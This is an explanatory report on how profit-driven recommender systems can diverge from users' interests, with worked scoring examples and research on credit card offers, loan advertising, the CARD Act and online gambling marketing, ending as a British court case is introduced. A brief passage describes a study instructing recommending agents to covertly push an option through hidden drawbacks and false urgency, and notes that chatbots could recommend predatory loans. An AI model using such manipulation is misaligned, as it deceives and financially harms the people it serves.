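# Commercially optimised recommendations and the interests of the people they influence

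## How a recommendation is scored, and what separating profit from the person's interest would mean

A recommender system is software that selects a few items from a large stock to show a person and puts them in order. Shops use recommenders to suggest products, booking sites to sort hotels, lenders to choose which offer a customer receives, and social networks to fill a feed. Chatbots have begun to recommend things to buy during conversations. Some selection is unavoidable, since nobody can read through every hotel listing in Paris. Franck and Peitz (2026), in *Foreclosure and Exploitation through Recommendation Power*, therefore reject the unfiltered list as a standard of comparison and regard choosing and ordering as part of the service.

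The firms that run recommenders mostly want them to make money, so they design them to maximise a quantity, called the objective, such as clicks, sales or profit. Often this does the person no harm, since a shop that guesses well what a customer wants sells more and saves the customer time. But the offer that earns the firm most may be one the customer would have been better off without, and whether the system picks it depends on what goes into the score.

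### From candidates to a ranking

*Beyond Personalization* (Abdollahpouri, Adomavicius and colleagues, 2019) defines a recommender as a function f(u, i, R). It takes a user u, an item i and a record R of past ratings, clicks or purchases, and returns a number used to sort the items. In a purely user-oriented system, that number predicts how much the user will like the item. Once the number also reflects the interests of sellers or the platform, it only determines the order of the items, and a high place in the list no longer implies a good match.

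The work runs in four steps: collect candidates, predict the person's response to each, multiply the prediction by a payoff, and rank. The social network X published the code of its main feed in January 2026, as PPC Land reported in *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026), and the documentation of the May release lays the steps out. To find candidates, X (2026) gathers recent posts from accounts that the person follows and adds posts from strangers that match the person's past activity. Filters remove duplicates, old posts and blocked authors. A neural network then estimates fifteen probabilities for each remaining post, among them the chance that the person will like it, reply to it, linger over it, block its author or report it. The score is a weighted sum:

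score = Σ (weight × probability of the action)

Likes and reposts carry positive weights, while blocks, mutes and reports carry negative ones. Nearly all the positively weighted signals are forms of engagement, meaning measured activity such as clicks, replies, viewing time and return visits.

The weights represent a payoff, which depends on how the firm earns its money. *Economic Recommender Systems* (De Biasio, Navarin and Jannach, 2023), a review of 135 papers, describes the usual pattern. A retailer such as Walmart earns money on each sale, so it may want to move customers towards higher-margin goods. YouTube sells advertising and gains from clicks. Netflix sells subscriptions, and people who use the service more tend to keep paying for it.

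In retail, the payoff can be measured in dollars. Heng (2026), in *StoBasket*, a design from the software vendor Tote AI, gives the example of a basket with regular burger patties. The shop earns $1.50 on these and $3.00 on premium patties, so a swap gains it $1.50. If half of shoppers accept the swap and showing the offer costs ten cents, the offer is worth 0.5 × $1.50 − $0.10 = $0.65. Cheddar would not replace anything in the basket, so it would earn its full $1.20, but only one shopper in ten accepts it. With a display cost of five cents, that offer is worth 0.1 × $1.20 − $0.05 = $0.07, so the premium patties score higher. Heng includes the shopper's attention in the cost of showing an offer, but the calculation does not consider whether the shopper is better off with premium patties.

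### Two products and four payoffs

Suppose a shop can recommend one of two products. Product A has a 10% chance of selling, earns the shop $5 and is worth $12 more to the buyer than its price. Product B has a 6% chance of selling, earns the shop $20 and leaves the buyer $3 worse off. For simplicity, assume neither would sell without the recommendation.

In *Welfare-Optimized Recommender Systems* (2022), Heymann, Vasile and Rohde of the advertising company Criteo score products by multiplying the chance of a sale by its value. They list four possible meanings of "value": a count of sales, the buyer's gain, the seller's revenue, or the buyer's and seller's combined gain. If margin replaces revenue, the two products compare as follows.

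| Payoff per sale | Product A | Product B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count of sales | 10% × 1 = 0.10 | 6% × 1 = 0.06 | A |
| Seller's margin | 10% × $5 = $0.50 | 6% × $20 = $1.20 | B |
| Buyer's gain | 10% × $12 = $1.20 | 6% × −$3 = −$0.18 | A |
| Both together | 10% × $17 = $1.70 | 6% × $17 = $1.02 | A |

B ranks first only when the payoff is the seller's margin. All four rows use the same predictions and differ only in the payoff, so a more accurate model of what people buy would not help the buyer here.

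A shop could keep its profit motive and still give the buyer some weight. Let w be the value that the shop places on a dollar of the buyer's benefit, next to a dollar of its own profit. Product A wins when

0.50 + 1.20w > 1.20 − 0.18w,

which gives 1.38w > 0.70, or w above about 0.51. A shop that valued a customer's dollar at a little over half its own would recommend A.

Franck and Peitz express the same idea with weights that add up to one. Their recommender ranks offers by λ(v − p) + (1 − λ)(p − c), where v is the offer's value to the buyer, p its price and c the seller's cost. At λ = 1 only the buyer counts. At λ = ½ both sides count equally, and the price cancels out because it only moves money from one to the other. Below ½, a higher price raises an offer's score. In the two-product example the ranking changes at λ of about 0.34, so the rule can give the seller's profit much more weight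 than the buyer's gain and still choose A. Calculating these scores requires knowing the buyer's gain or loss, the $12 and the −$3, which the shop has to infer because it records only the sale and the margin.

### What counts as the person's interest

The easiest way to infer what is good for people is to assume that their choices show it, an assumption called revealed preference. Heymann and colleagues build this into their model, in which a rational shopper either buys the item whose price is furthest below what they would be willing to pay or buys nothing. Apart from random noise, nobody in such a model makes a purchase that leaves them worse off, so the model cannot include product B.

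This assumption can change the recommendation. A shop with w = 0.6 recommends A when it knows what buyers actually gain. If it instead treats each sale of B as proof that the buyer gained $3, B's score rises to $1.20 + 0.6 × $0.18, or about $1.31, compared with $1.22 for A. The shop then recommends B, believing it has properly accounted for the buyer's interest.

Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz (2023), in *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems*, a paper from Google, first equate a user's predicted affinity for an item with the benefit the user gets from it, then list reasons why the resulting system would not deserve the name "benevolent". Among them are that the system can only estimate preferences and that people benefit from long use of a service, not from a single item. Recommendations can also distort the data the system later learns from. The model in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration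 of Consumption* (2026), a study of Netflix, assumes that recommending a title adds a bonus to the value the viewer sees in it. If a viewer's favourite film is worth 5 to them, another film is worth 4 and the bonus is 2, recommending the second film makes it seem worth 6. The viewer watches it, so the log makes it look like the film they prefer.

A considered preference is what a person says they want when they stop to think about it. Someone who opens a video app at eleven at night and closes it at two has chosen three hours of video, but may say the next morning that they wanted twenty minutes. People misremember and give answers that flatter them, but their answers can reveal regret about time that a viewing-time measure would count as a success. Research on social media feeds has directly compared what people choose with what they say they want, and found real gaps.

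The remaining standard is later outcomes, such as how the person slept, whether the debt got paid, or whether the job lasted. These can contradict a considered preference as well as a choice, as when somebody thinks hard about an investment, wants it, and loses the money. They are also slow to arrive and hard to attribute to one recommendation, and a count of good outcomes may still leave something out. *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get* (2026) derives the best ranking of vacancies for a job seeker, which orders them by the product of the chance of applying, the chance of getting the job after applying, and the expected gain from getting it. Ranking by applications ignores who gets hired. Ranking by hires is better, but it treats a life-changing job and one barely worth taking as equal.

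"Interest" below means what is good for the person, and findings about it depend on which measure the researchers used. A trial that counts purchases and a trial that asks people how they feel a month later can produce different results that are both correct.

### Informing, persuading and manipulating

Product B's 6% also depends partly on how the shop presents the offer. Informing someone means giving them true and relevant facts and leaving the choice to them. Persuading them means openly pushing for one choice, with reasons or appeals they can recognise and weigh. Manipulating them means getting them to make a choice by a method that would probably fail if they saw it clearly, such as hiding an aim or inventing a deadline.

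The same facts can serve more than one of these. *The User Asks, Platforms Compete* (2026) gave competing platforms the same account of a user's need, along with evidence on the item each had found, and varied whether the recommendation put evidence first, read like a neutral adviser's, or exaggerated. *Same Dangerous Objective, Opposite Advice* (2026) went further, with an instruction to push one option covertly even when it was not the best for the user. The manipulative tactics in the instruction were to obscure the option's drawbacks, invent drawbacks for its rival, exploit the user's uncertainty or wish for a quick decision, and create false urgency.

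Suppose a page that hides B's defect raises the chance of a sale from 6% to 9%. Expected profit rises from $1.20 to $1.80, and the buyer's expected loss rises from 18 cents to 27 cents. A score that multiplies predicted sales by margin includes the extra profit but not the extra loss. If engineers test several versions of a page and keep the one that sells most, they will keep the one that hides the defect if it sells best, even if no one at the shop intends to deceive buyers.

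### Two meanings of separation

Saying that profit and the person's interest "can be separated" may mean two things. The first is compatibility, which means that a firm can pursue profit through its recommendations without harming the people who receive them. The second is independence, which means that what the firm earns doesn't affect what it recommends. A firm could achieve compatibility without independence, as an honest shopkeeper on commission does.

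The argument that profit is compatible with the person's interest is that customers leave when recommendations serve them badly. De Biasio and colleagues distinguish methods that raise profit by fitting offers better to what customers need and can afford from methods that push customers towards whatever is profitable. They write that the second kind "may not recommend what is best for users", and warn that firms making irrelevant or manipulative suggestions lose their customers' trust and eventually the customers. *De-centering the (Traditional) User* (2025) describes how a system can find the limit on favouring profit by tuning a cut-off. The system looks for profitable items only among those with a predicted rating above the cut-off. A low cut-off of 3.0 lets in more profitable items, but users turn some of them down and may tire of the service. In the worked example, a cut-off of 4.5 earns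 the most.

This protection covers only suggestions that customers can recognise as poor. Product B sells because some customers cannot recognise that it is a poor suggestion. In theory, the market may not correct this problem. Peitz and Sobolev (2025), in *Inflated Recommendations*, model a monopolist that sells a good whose quality buyers learn only by using it, and find conditions under which the firm's personalised recommendations reduce welfare.

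Google's founders were early advocates of keeping search engines independent of advertisers. In *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*, Brin and Page (1998) described the prototype they had built as doctoral students at Stanford, and added an appendix on advertising and mixed motives. A search for "cellular phone" on the prototype returned, near the top, a study of how phone calls distract drivers. They observed that an engine that took money for phone advertisements would have trouble justifying that result to its advertisers. They expected advertising-funded engines to be "inherently biased towards the advertisers and away from the needs of the consumers".

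Brin and Page's evidence was anecdotal. One engine, OpenText, had reportedly sold top places for particular searches, and the outcry contributed to its failure. Another large engine failed to return an airline's home page when people searched for the airline's name, and the airline had bought an expensive advertisement tied to that search. Brin and Page worried more about bias too small to cause an outcry. An engine could slightly raise the scores of friendly companies and lower those of competitors, and users would hardly be able to tell. They granted that advertisers with new products would always have a use, but they thought the mixed incentives were serious enough that there needed to be a competitive search engine that was transparent and "in the academic realm".

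Financial regulation has tried a more ordinary way of separating profit from advice. French Business Law describes French rules under which an adviser who claims independence must assess a sufficiently wide range of products, not only those of its own group. The adviser must also refuse commissions from third parties or pass them on to the client in full, except for small non-monetary benefits. This removes the payment attached to each recommendation, but the adviser may still have other reasons to favour some products. Jeon and Drugov (2026), in *Dynamic Recommendation Bias*, study a streaming platform that pays content providers a fixed fee, as Netflix does, and so gains nothing immediately from steering a viewer to one film over another. It still gains over time, because steering viewers to its own productions strengthens its position in the next negotiation. The platform also wants to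 raise what users expect from the service, which gives it a reason to favour whichever content looked better at the outset.

In *Recommendation Power* (September 2026), Franck and Peitz take independent advice as the benchmark and compare it with fifteen other objectives that can pull a platform's recommendations away from it. In the two-product example, independent advice would rank by the buyer's gain alone. Several of the fifteen objectives bring in money directly, such as earning from other sellers' transactions, favouring the platform's own offers, and sponsored recommendation, in which a seller pays to be recommended. Others benefit the platform later, such as engagement and retention, or preserving its position as the gateway between buyers and sellers. The list also includes public welfare and the safety of the platform, so a departure from the benchmark need not be sinister.

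Hotel booking shows how hard it is to infer a ranking's objective from its results. Booking.com's *How we work* (2025) says that the commission a hotel pays can influence its place in the default order, although clicks and bookings often count for a great deal. ZEW's *Hotels Get Worse Rankings When Listed Cheaper on Other Websites* reports that hotels that charge less on their own site or on another platform get worse positions in the recommended results, which such notices do not explain. It looks as if the platform is protecting its position as an intermediary, but the pattern could also arise without that aim, because travellers who find the cheaper price book elsewhere, and a ranking that rewards bookings then pushes the hotel down. Franck and Peitz caution that differences in ranking do not by themselves show what causes them.

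Credit offers, gambling promotions, advertisements, social feeds, rankings optimised for long-term results and shopping chatbots all involve a prediction and a payoff, though they differ in most other respects. Asking the same three questions about each makes them comparable.

1. What did the model predict, and what was it rewarded for? A forecast of clicks multiplied by advertising revenue and a forecast of late payments multiplied by fees are the same arithmetic with very different consequences.
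2. Did the profit come from serving the person or from their mistakes? Product A earns its margin from something the buyer is glad to have. Product B earns it only from buyers who misjudge, and a firm with enough data can forecast who they will be.
3. Could the person find out, and leave? A bad restaurant tip reveals itself over dinner. Financial advice may never do so: a contribution to Oxford Law Blogs (2026) classes it among services whose value clients cannot easily judge even afterwards, while commissions give advisers a reason to exploit that ignorance.

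## Credit card and loan offers aimed at predictable mistakes

A credit card offer is a recommendation from a lender, which decides who receives it and on what terms. The lender can base that decision on a default model, which estimates the chance that a customer will fail to repay, and on a profit model, which estimates how much the lender will earn from the customer after losses and costs. The safest customers are not always the most profitable. In the United States, most card issuers screen applicants with a FICO score, a widely used credit score, and their own risk measures, according to *Regulating Consumer Financial Products* (Agarwal, Chomsisengphet and colleagues, 2015).

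### Predicting default and predicting profit

Suppose a lender has two customers and would lose $2,000 if either defaulted. Ana pays her bill in full every month, and the lender earns $30 a year from the fees shops pay when she uses her card. Ben uses his card less but pays late four times a year, and the lender charges him $35 each time.

| Over one year | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of default | 1% | 3% |
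| Expected loss | $20 | $60 |
| Fees from shops | $30 | $20 |
| Late fees | $0 | $140 |
| Expected profit | $10 | $100 |

A model that predicts default ranks Ana first, while one that predicts profit ranks Ben first. The lender and the customer partly share the aim of avoiding default, since few people benefit from a loan they cannot repay. The profit forecast also includes Ben's late fees, regardless of whether he knowingly accepted them or did not expect them.

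A late fee is a back-loaded fee, a charge that falls due later and is easy to overlook when signing up. Suppose Ben chose between two cards. One cost $60 a year and had no late fee, while the other had no annual fee but charged $35 for each late payment. He expected to pay late once, so he took the second card, which looked $25 cheaper. He then paid late four times, which cost him $140, or $80 more than the first card. Even two late payments would have made the second card more expensive.

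If Ben had foreseen four late payments, he would have taken the $60 card, so the lender earns the $140 only because he misjudged. This is a predictable mistake, a regular error that a firm can forecast from data. A profit model can find people like Ben without any variable for mistakes. If past customers with similar records paid a lot in late fees, the model gives him a high score and the lender sends him the free card.

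### How a small misjudgement becomes expensive

*Exploiting Naïvete about Self-Control in the Credit Market* (Heidhues and Kőszegi, 2010) explains why lenders would design such contracts even when they compete for customers. In the paper's model, a borrower takes out a loan and repays it over two later periods. When the first repayment is due, the borrower is tempted to postpone it because they give the later repayment only a fraction β of its full weight. When signing the contract, the borrower expects this fraction to be β̂. A borrower whose β̂ equals β predicts their own behaviour correctly, while one whose β̂ is higher than β overestimates their self-control and is called naive.

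A simplified example shows how a lender can profit from the gap. A borrower can pay $100 next month or $130 the month after. Suppose the borrower's forecast, β̂, is 0.8, but the true value, β, is 0.7. In advance, the borrower expects to weigh the later payment as 0.8 × $130 = $104, and so expects to pay the $100 on time. When the bill arrives, the borrower weighs the later payment as only 0.7 × $130 = $91, so postpones and pays $30 extra. Any later payment between $125 and about $143 would have the same effect, and the lender earns most near the top of that range. If the forecast were almost right, with β̂ at 0.71, the range would be much narrower, but the penalty would still exceed $40.

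In the full model, too, slight overconfidence can be very costly, because lenders set large penalties that the borrower expects to avoid. The borrower also underestimates the cost of the loan and so borrows too much. The penalties persist under competition because lenders compete by making the on-time schedule look cheap, and they break even on the customers who fall behind.

Heidhues and Kőszegi measure the borrower's interest by what the borrower wanted when signing, which is close to a considered preference. By that measure, a ban on large penalties for postponing small amounts can help, because a borrower who is not too naive makes a smaller forecasting error when the penalty for a small delay is also small. Opponents of such bans say that lenders would offer less credit. The model predicts this too, but in the model the reduction benefits people who had been borrowing too much. The model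 also assumes that nobody defaults, a risk that real lenders have to weigh.

### What card issuers put in the post

Ru and Schoar (2020), in *Do credit card companies screen for behavioural biases?*, looked for signs of offers aimed at predictable mistakes in the letters that card issuers sent to American households. Each month, a market research company paid a panel of more than 4,000 households to hand over all the card offers they received. The collection contains more than 1.3 million offers from March 1999 to February 2016. The main analysis uses the 849,672 offers sent before 2008, to exclude the effects of the financial crisis and a 2009 law on card fees.

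Shrouding means presenting an unattractive term so that few people notice it. The two economists measured it by running scans of the letters through text-recognition software. Scans were available for about three-quarters of the offers. They recorded whether each term appeared on the envelope or the first page of the letter, or only on later pages. They also recorded the size, colour and boldness of the type, and used sentence length and the share of complex words to score how hard each page was to read.

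Issuers put the attractive terms on the front of the offer. Every offer with cash back or air miles showed them there, as did about 90% of those with a low introductory ("teaser") interest rate. Only 6% of offers showed the late fee on the front, 7% the fee for exceeding the credit limit, and 4% the penalty interest rate for customers who fall behind. Late fees shown on the front averaged $27.89, compared with $34.63 for the rest.

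Ru and Schoar then compared offers to households with different levels of education, which they used as a stand-in for financial knowledge. They controlled for income, age, household composition, state and bank. Their main data had no credit scores, so they repeated the analysis for 2000 to 2007 on a version of the data that included them. The table shows how offers to people with a graduate degree differed from offers to people who had not finished high school.

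| Term | Average offer | Difference for graduates | Difference with credit scores added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late fee | $33.19 | −$0.65 | −$0.11 |
| Over-limit fee | $30.16 | −$1.18 | −$0.83 |
| Penalty interest rate | 26.13% | −0.28 points | −0.13 points |
| Annual fee | $11.03 | +$1.29 | +$2.52 |
| Teaser rate on purchases | 44% of offers | −4.8 points | −3.9 points |

Less-educated households received offers with lower initial charges and higher later ones. Their letters were also 2.6 percentage points more likely to omit the late fee from the front, and the language on the back pages was harder to read. These differences appeared within individual banks, so they were not just a result of different banks serving different customers.

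The differences by education are small, however. At 65 cents per late payment, a less-educated cardholder who pays late four times a year pays $2.60 more than a more-educated one, while the late fees themselves total more than $130. Controlling for credit scores also removes most of the late-fee gap, though it roughly doubles the gap in annual fees. The evidence that issuers hide back-loaded fees from nearly everyone is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they charge less-educated people higher ones.

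Ru and Schoar also looked for offers that no attentive customer should accept. They called an offer dominated if similar households received another in the same year that was better on all fourteen measured terms, including interest rates, fees, rewards and credit limit. A bank gains from sending a dominated offer only if some recipients fail to compare. When Ru and Schoar compared only offers from the same bank, 16.6% of those sent to people without a high school diploma were dominated, against 12.5% of those sent to people with a graduate degree. High school graduates had the lowest share, at 12.1%, so the share did not fall steadily with education.

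An earlier version of the study, summarised in NBER's *Do Credit Card Companies Screen for Behavioral Biases?* (2016), also examined how banks passed on their borrowing costs. When those costs rose, late and over-limit fees, which are easy to overlook, rose in offers to less-educated customers. In offers to better-educated customers, those fees fell, while the more visible regular interest rates and annual fees rose.

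### Default risk as a limit on exploitation

A lender that attracts people who underestimate what a card will cost may end up with customers who cannot pay. Ben's late fees bring the lender $140 a year, but a default would cost it about fourteen years of those fees. Lenders that consider this risk would be expected to rely more on back-loaded fees when customers become less likely to default.

Ru and Schoar tested this with changes in unemployment insurance. More generous benefits help people who lose their jobs to keep paying their bills, which makes them safer customers but doesn't improve their understanding of contracts. Ru and Schoar calculated the most that a jobless person could receive in each state. In Alabama in 2000, for example, the maximum was $4,940, or 26 weeks at $190. They then identified years when this maximum rose by at least 10%, and compared card offers before and after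 the rise with offers in other states.

After an increase, late fees rose by 91 cents, or 2.7%, and the share of offers with a teaser rate rose by about 12 percentage points from an average of 65%. Issuers moved late fees and penalty rates off the front more often, and they simplified the language on the front. Regular interest rates and annual fees did not change detectably. Late fees rose about 22 cents more for households without a college education.

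The pattern suggests that fear of default had been holding issuers back. However, late fees were already 66 cents higher three months before the benefit increases took effect, which weakens the evidence. Issuers may have anticipated the increases, or something else may have been pushing fees up in those states. Even if fear of default does restrain issuers, it protects customers only from charges that would make them default, so those who can afford to keep paying late fees get no protection.

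### Do back-loaded terms simply suit people short of cash?

One explanation is that less-educated customers receive back-loaded offers because they want them. A household with little money this month may sensibly prefer a card that costs nothing now and more later. *Credit Card Pricing*, a paper on the 2009 law, gives a related explanation, in which lenders use fees to adjust the price of credit as they learn more about a borrower, such as charging for a late payment because it is a sign of risk.

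Ru and Schoar answer that a lender would advertise terms that customers want. People who plan to delay payments need to know what delay costs, yet issuers left that information off the front of their letters. They also compared cards with teaser rates, which attract people who intend to borrow, with cards that reward spending. The teaser-rate cards had higher late fees ($34.55 against $32.18) and higher over-limit fees ($32.25 against $24.26), and a larger share of their letters left the late fee off the front. Dominated offers are even harder to explain as a service to people short of cash, because they too would be better off with the better card.

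The evidence on income and credit scores is less clear. If back-loaded fees served people short of cash, late fees should fall as income rises, but among people with the same education they rose slightly. Over-limit fees did fall with income. Ru and Schoar also point out that people with high credit scores received more back-loaded offers, but this measure is an index that combines several terms. Late fees were $0.67 lower for the group with the highest scores than for the group with the lowest, and over-limit fees were $1.49 lower. The index rose largely because people with high scores also paid much lower annual fees.

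Both explanations may be partly true, since a late fee can compensate a lender for risk and also bring in money from people who did not expect to pay it. Risk explains why lenders charge the fee, but not why they would hide it. The study covers offers, not the accounts people later opened, so it cannot show how much of the fee income came from mistakes.

### Persuasion without hidden fees

Lenders can also increase borrowing through the design of a letter, without hidden charges. Bertrand, Karlan and colleagues (2010), in *What's Advertising Content Worth?*, ran an experiment with a large South African lender that made small, short-term loans to low-income workers. The lender wrote to 53,194 former clients, offering each a loan at a randomly chosen interest rate between 3.25% and 11.75% a month. It also randomly varied eight features of the letter, such as the photograph, the number of example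 loans, a comparison with competitors' rates and the mention of a prize draw for mobile phones. The lender charged no application fees or surcharges, so the experiment tested persuasion separately from the effect of hidden charges.

About 8.5% of the clients applied before their deadline. Cutting the monthly interest rate by one percentage point raised that share by 0.3 points. Three features of the letter had about twice that effect:

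- showing a photograph of an attractive woman instead of a man;
- giving one example loan instead of four;
- leaving out any suggested use for the money.

Each of these changes raised applications by about as much as cutting the monthly interest rate by two points, a quarter of the average rate offered. The lender charged interest on the original sum for the whole term. A two-point cut on a typical four-month loan of 1,000 rand would therefore have cost it 80 rand, whereas changing the photograph cost almost nothing.

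The individual results are less certain than that comparison suggests. All three effects were statistically significant among men but not among women. Tested together, the content features had an effect only narrowly distinguishable from chance. The experiment could detect a single feature's effect only if it was at least as large as that of a two-percentage-point cut in the interest rate, so it would have missed smaller effects and may have overestimated the ones it found.

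Bertrand and colleagues found no sign that the persuasive features attracted people who later defaulted, though with only 3,944 borrowers they could have missed a moderate effect. They did not measure whether borrowers were glad to have taken the loan. They found that people's choices about expensive credit changed with details that did not affect its cost, which makes those choices a poor guide to what the loan was worth to them.

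The researchers based most of the features on earlier psychology research, but had only modest success in predicting which would work. The photograph matched to the client's race, the comparison with competitors and the prize draw did not detectably raise applications.

### What the CARD Act changed

Customers learn about fees from their bills, but slowly. Ru and Schoar cite an analysis of more than four million card transactions in which customers paid an average of about $14 a month in fees and took four years to cut them by about three-quarters. Heidhues and Kőszegi point out that naive borrowers may also put off looking for a better deal, or switch to a lender whose contract has the same design.

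In 2009 the US Congress passed the Credit Card Accountability Responsibility and Disclosure Act (CARD Act). Chris Dodd, its lead sponsor in the Senate, said that the industry's business model was designed "to induce mistakes and trap consumers into debt". The act barred lenders from charging an over-limit fee unless the customer had agreed in advance to allow transactions above the limit. It also required them to send bills at least 21 days before payment was due, and to print on each monthly bill how much it would cost to pay off the balance by making only minimum payments.

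Agarwal and colleagues measured the law's effects using the records of 160 million accounts at the eight largest US banks, from January 2008 to December 2012. The law covered consumer cards but not small-business cards, which the same banks sold to similar people. The two kinds of card had followed similar trends before the law, so the researchers attributed their later divergence to the law.

| Customers | Fall in fees, as a share of the average balance | Fall per account each year |
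|---|---|---|
| Credit score below 660 | 5.3 points | $57.69 |
| Credit score above 660 | 0.5 points | $7.59 |
| All | 1.6 points | $22.58 |

Over-limit fees accounted for most of the fall in fees among people with low credit scores. Across all US card balances, the limits on fees saved borrowers an estimated $11.9 billion a year. The new information on bills had a much smaller effect. The share of accounts paying enough to clear the balance in three years rose by 0.4 percentage points from 5.3%, saving an estimated $57 million a year in interest at most, about 0.5% of the saving from the fee limits.

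Banks had warned that they would have to recover lost fees by raising interest rates or lending less. Agarwal and colleagues found no increase in interest charges, before or after the law took effect, even on new accounts, where banks had more freedom to change their terms. Credit limits and average balances did not fall either. Their best estimate is that banks recovered none of the lost fees, but they could rule out only a recovery of more than 61%. Even if banks had recovered 61%, customers would still have saved about $4.6 billion a year. The estimate for the number of new accounts was too imprecise to rule out a meaningful fall, and the data end less than three years after the main rules came into force.

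The lack of a visible offset also helps to explain where the money had come from. In a fully competitive market, lenders would already have been passing fee income on to customers through cheaper terms elsewhere, and would have had to withdraw those terms when the fees disappeared. If customers had considered every fee when choosing a card, a lender could have replaced a lost fee with an equally large visible charge without losing business. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that fee limits can reduce total costs only where competition is imperfect and customers overlook some charges.

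That result may not carry over to rules that restrict lending itself. Americans borrowed $35 billion from payday lenders in 2016 and paid $6 billion in interest and fees, according to *Are High Interest Loans Predatory* (2020). Taking away the option of these loans makes borrowers worse off if they judge their own interests correctly, but it may help them if they underestimate how much they will go on borrowing. The CARD Act avoided much of this dilemma because it removed charges that many people had not planned to pay while letting most people keep their access to a card.

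### From mailing lists to machine learning

These findings concern older targeting methods. Ru and Schoar studied letters sent to households with particular characteristics, the kind of information banks could buy from consumer data companies. They used software to help read the letters, but did not test a machine-learning model that chose the recipients. The South African lender assigned its offers at random, and the CARD Act study measured fees rather than the methods behind them. None of this work shows how much more lenders earn from people's mistakes when they use a modern model.

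Schoar expects the problem to grow. In an interview, *What an MIT professor learned analyzing 1 million credit card offers* (2018), she said that the better companies can model people's biases, the more they can use those biases for "extracting rents from us", or catch people when they are not paying attention. Companies could target such moments more precisely with a model that updates with every transaction than with a mailing list, and a chatbot that recommends a predatory loan could also adapt its wording. Ru and Schoar acknowledge that the same tools can also match people with products they want.

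Which of these happens depends on what the lender learns about its customers. *Naïveté-Based Discrimination* (Heidhues and Kőszegi, 2017) illustrates this with a monopoly bank, some of whose customers overdraw by $2 more than the others. Suppose first that these customers really value the convenience. If the bank can identify them, it earns most by charging them a higher account fee and letting them overdraw for free. It may also open cheaper accounts for people its old prices had shut out, in which case better prediction widens access and leaves nobody worse off.

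Suppose instead that the extra overdrafts are mistakes. The naive customers who make them do not expect to, and will not pay a higher account fee, so the bank can profit only by raising the overdraft fee. If a quarter of customers are naive and the bank cannot identify them, it charges everyone 50 cents per dollar overdrawn, and each naive customer ends up $1 worse off than without an account. If the bank can identify them, it charges them $2 per dollar, and each ends up $4 worse off than without an account. Averaged over all customers, being identified increases naive customers' losses by 75 cents and the bank's profit by about 38 cents. The rest of the loss benefits no one, because the higher fee also deters useful overdrafts.

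Competition does not solve the problem in this model. When banks cannot tell naive customers from careful ones, they compete for the naive customers' future fees by offering everyone a cheap account, which benefits careful customers. Once banks can tell them apart, careful customers lose that subsidy and naive customers still pay high fees. Heidhues and Kőszegi thought firms probably already discriminated this way, but acknowledged that direct evidence was limited.

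Another part of the CARD Act limited lenders' ability to raise a customer's interest rate when they learned something new about the customer's risk of default or likely response to a higher price. Nelson (2025), in *Private Information and Price Regulation in the US Credit Card Market*, found that differences in price between customers shrank by a third. Prices fell for high-risk borrowers and for those who responded little to price. They rose for others, and for more than 30% of the safest borrowers in the subprime market, which serves people with weak credit records, they rose above what the borrower was willing to pay. Lenders' predictions had kept credit affordable for those safer borrowers, but had also let lenders charge more to customers who were unlikely to leave.

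Nelson estimates that average prices fell and consumer surplus rose at all levels of credit score. Consumer surplus is the gap between what people are willing to pay and what they do pay. It therefore measures people's interests by their choices and doesn't account for the mistakes of those who underestimate how often they will carry a balance.

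## Marketing to online gamblers

Online gambling operators earn mainly from what their customers lose, whereas credit card lenders can profit from naive borrowers' late fees but also earn money from customers who pay on time. Many gamblers accept their losses as the price of entertainment, like the price of a cinema ticket. Others lose money they need and find it very hard to stop. An operator records the deposits and bets of both groups and can use those records to decide who receives its offers.

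### From a value score to a bonus

To decide how much to spend on keeping a customer, an operator can estimate what the customer will be worth in future. In simplified form, the estimate adds up the coming months:

value = Σ (chance of still playing × expected stakes × operator's margin) − cost of bonuses

Past deposits and losses help forecast how much a customer will stake, and frequency of play helps forecast whether they will keep playing. Someone who stakes £600 a month on slot games with a 5% margin loses £30 a month on average. If they are certain to play for a year, they are worth £360 to the operator before bonuses.

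Customers with a high score can receive free bets or a place in a VIP scheme with a personal account manager. A fall in activity can also prompt an offer. Jordan News' *What a gambling app knows about you* describes how Sky Bet's software labelled Gregg, a former customer, as someone to "win back" after he stopped gambling. One email, which the software had predicted he was likely to open, advertised a chance to win more than $40,000 on slots. Another model estimated that he would be worth about $1,500 if he started again. At that value, a free bet that cost the company $15 would pay for itself if it raised his chance of returning by one percentage point.

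*How big data is being cynically exploited by the gambling industry*, a campaign group's article on PoliticsHome, quotes an industry description of offering cash back to players whose balance has just reached zero. Such an offer reaches people when they might otherwise stop.

The patterns that raise a customer's value can also be signs of harm.

| Pattern in the account | Why it may raise expected revenue | Why it may indicate harm |
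|---|---|---|
| Several deposits in one day | More money to stake | The customer may be trying to win back losses |
| Bigger bets after a loss | Higher stakes at the same margin | The customer may be losing control |
| Cancelled withdrawals | The money stays in the account | The customer may be struggling to stop |
| Return after a long break | A lapsed customer is active again | An attempt to quit may have failed |

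An operator earns more when a customer loses more, but the financial harm depends largely on how much the customer can afford to lose. Someone who takes home £1,800 a month and loses £1,500 is probably in serious trouble. Someone who takes home £15,000 and loses £3,000 may be fine, but is worth twice as much to the operator. An operator that does not know their incomes might investigate only losses above £2,000, and so miss the first customer.

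### How much revenue comes from people with gambling problems

Researchers usually estimate the share of losses that comes from people with gambling problems by using surveys that ask people what they spend and screen them for those problems. If a fraction p of customers have a problem and lose r times as much as the others on average, their share of all losses is pr / (pr + 1 − p). With 1% of customers affected and losses 20 times as high, the share is 17%. If 2% are affected, the share is 29%. The estimate is therefore sensitive to how many heavy gamblers the survey misses. It is also sensitive to people misremembering or understating their losses.

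Australia's Productivity Commission, a government advisory body, estimated from surveys in its 2010 inquiry that problem gamblers accounted for about 40% of spending on gaming machines, with estimates ranging from 22% to 60%. In Britain, a House of Lords committee reported in 2020 that the industry made 60% of its profits from the 5% of gamblers who had a problem or were at risk of one. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the British one covers more kinds of gambling and includes people who are only at risk. Both suggest that operators would lose a lot of revenue if everyone with a gambling problem stopped, though neither is a current estimate for British online gambling.

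### RTM and Sky Betting and Gaming

A British court case has revealed in unusual detail how one operator, Sky Betting and Gaming, used its data. The claimant, called RTM in court to protect his identity, sued the company over its treatment of him between 2017 and about the start of 2019. He had been a problem gambler, and said that the company's marketing had led him to gamble and lose more.

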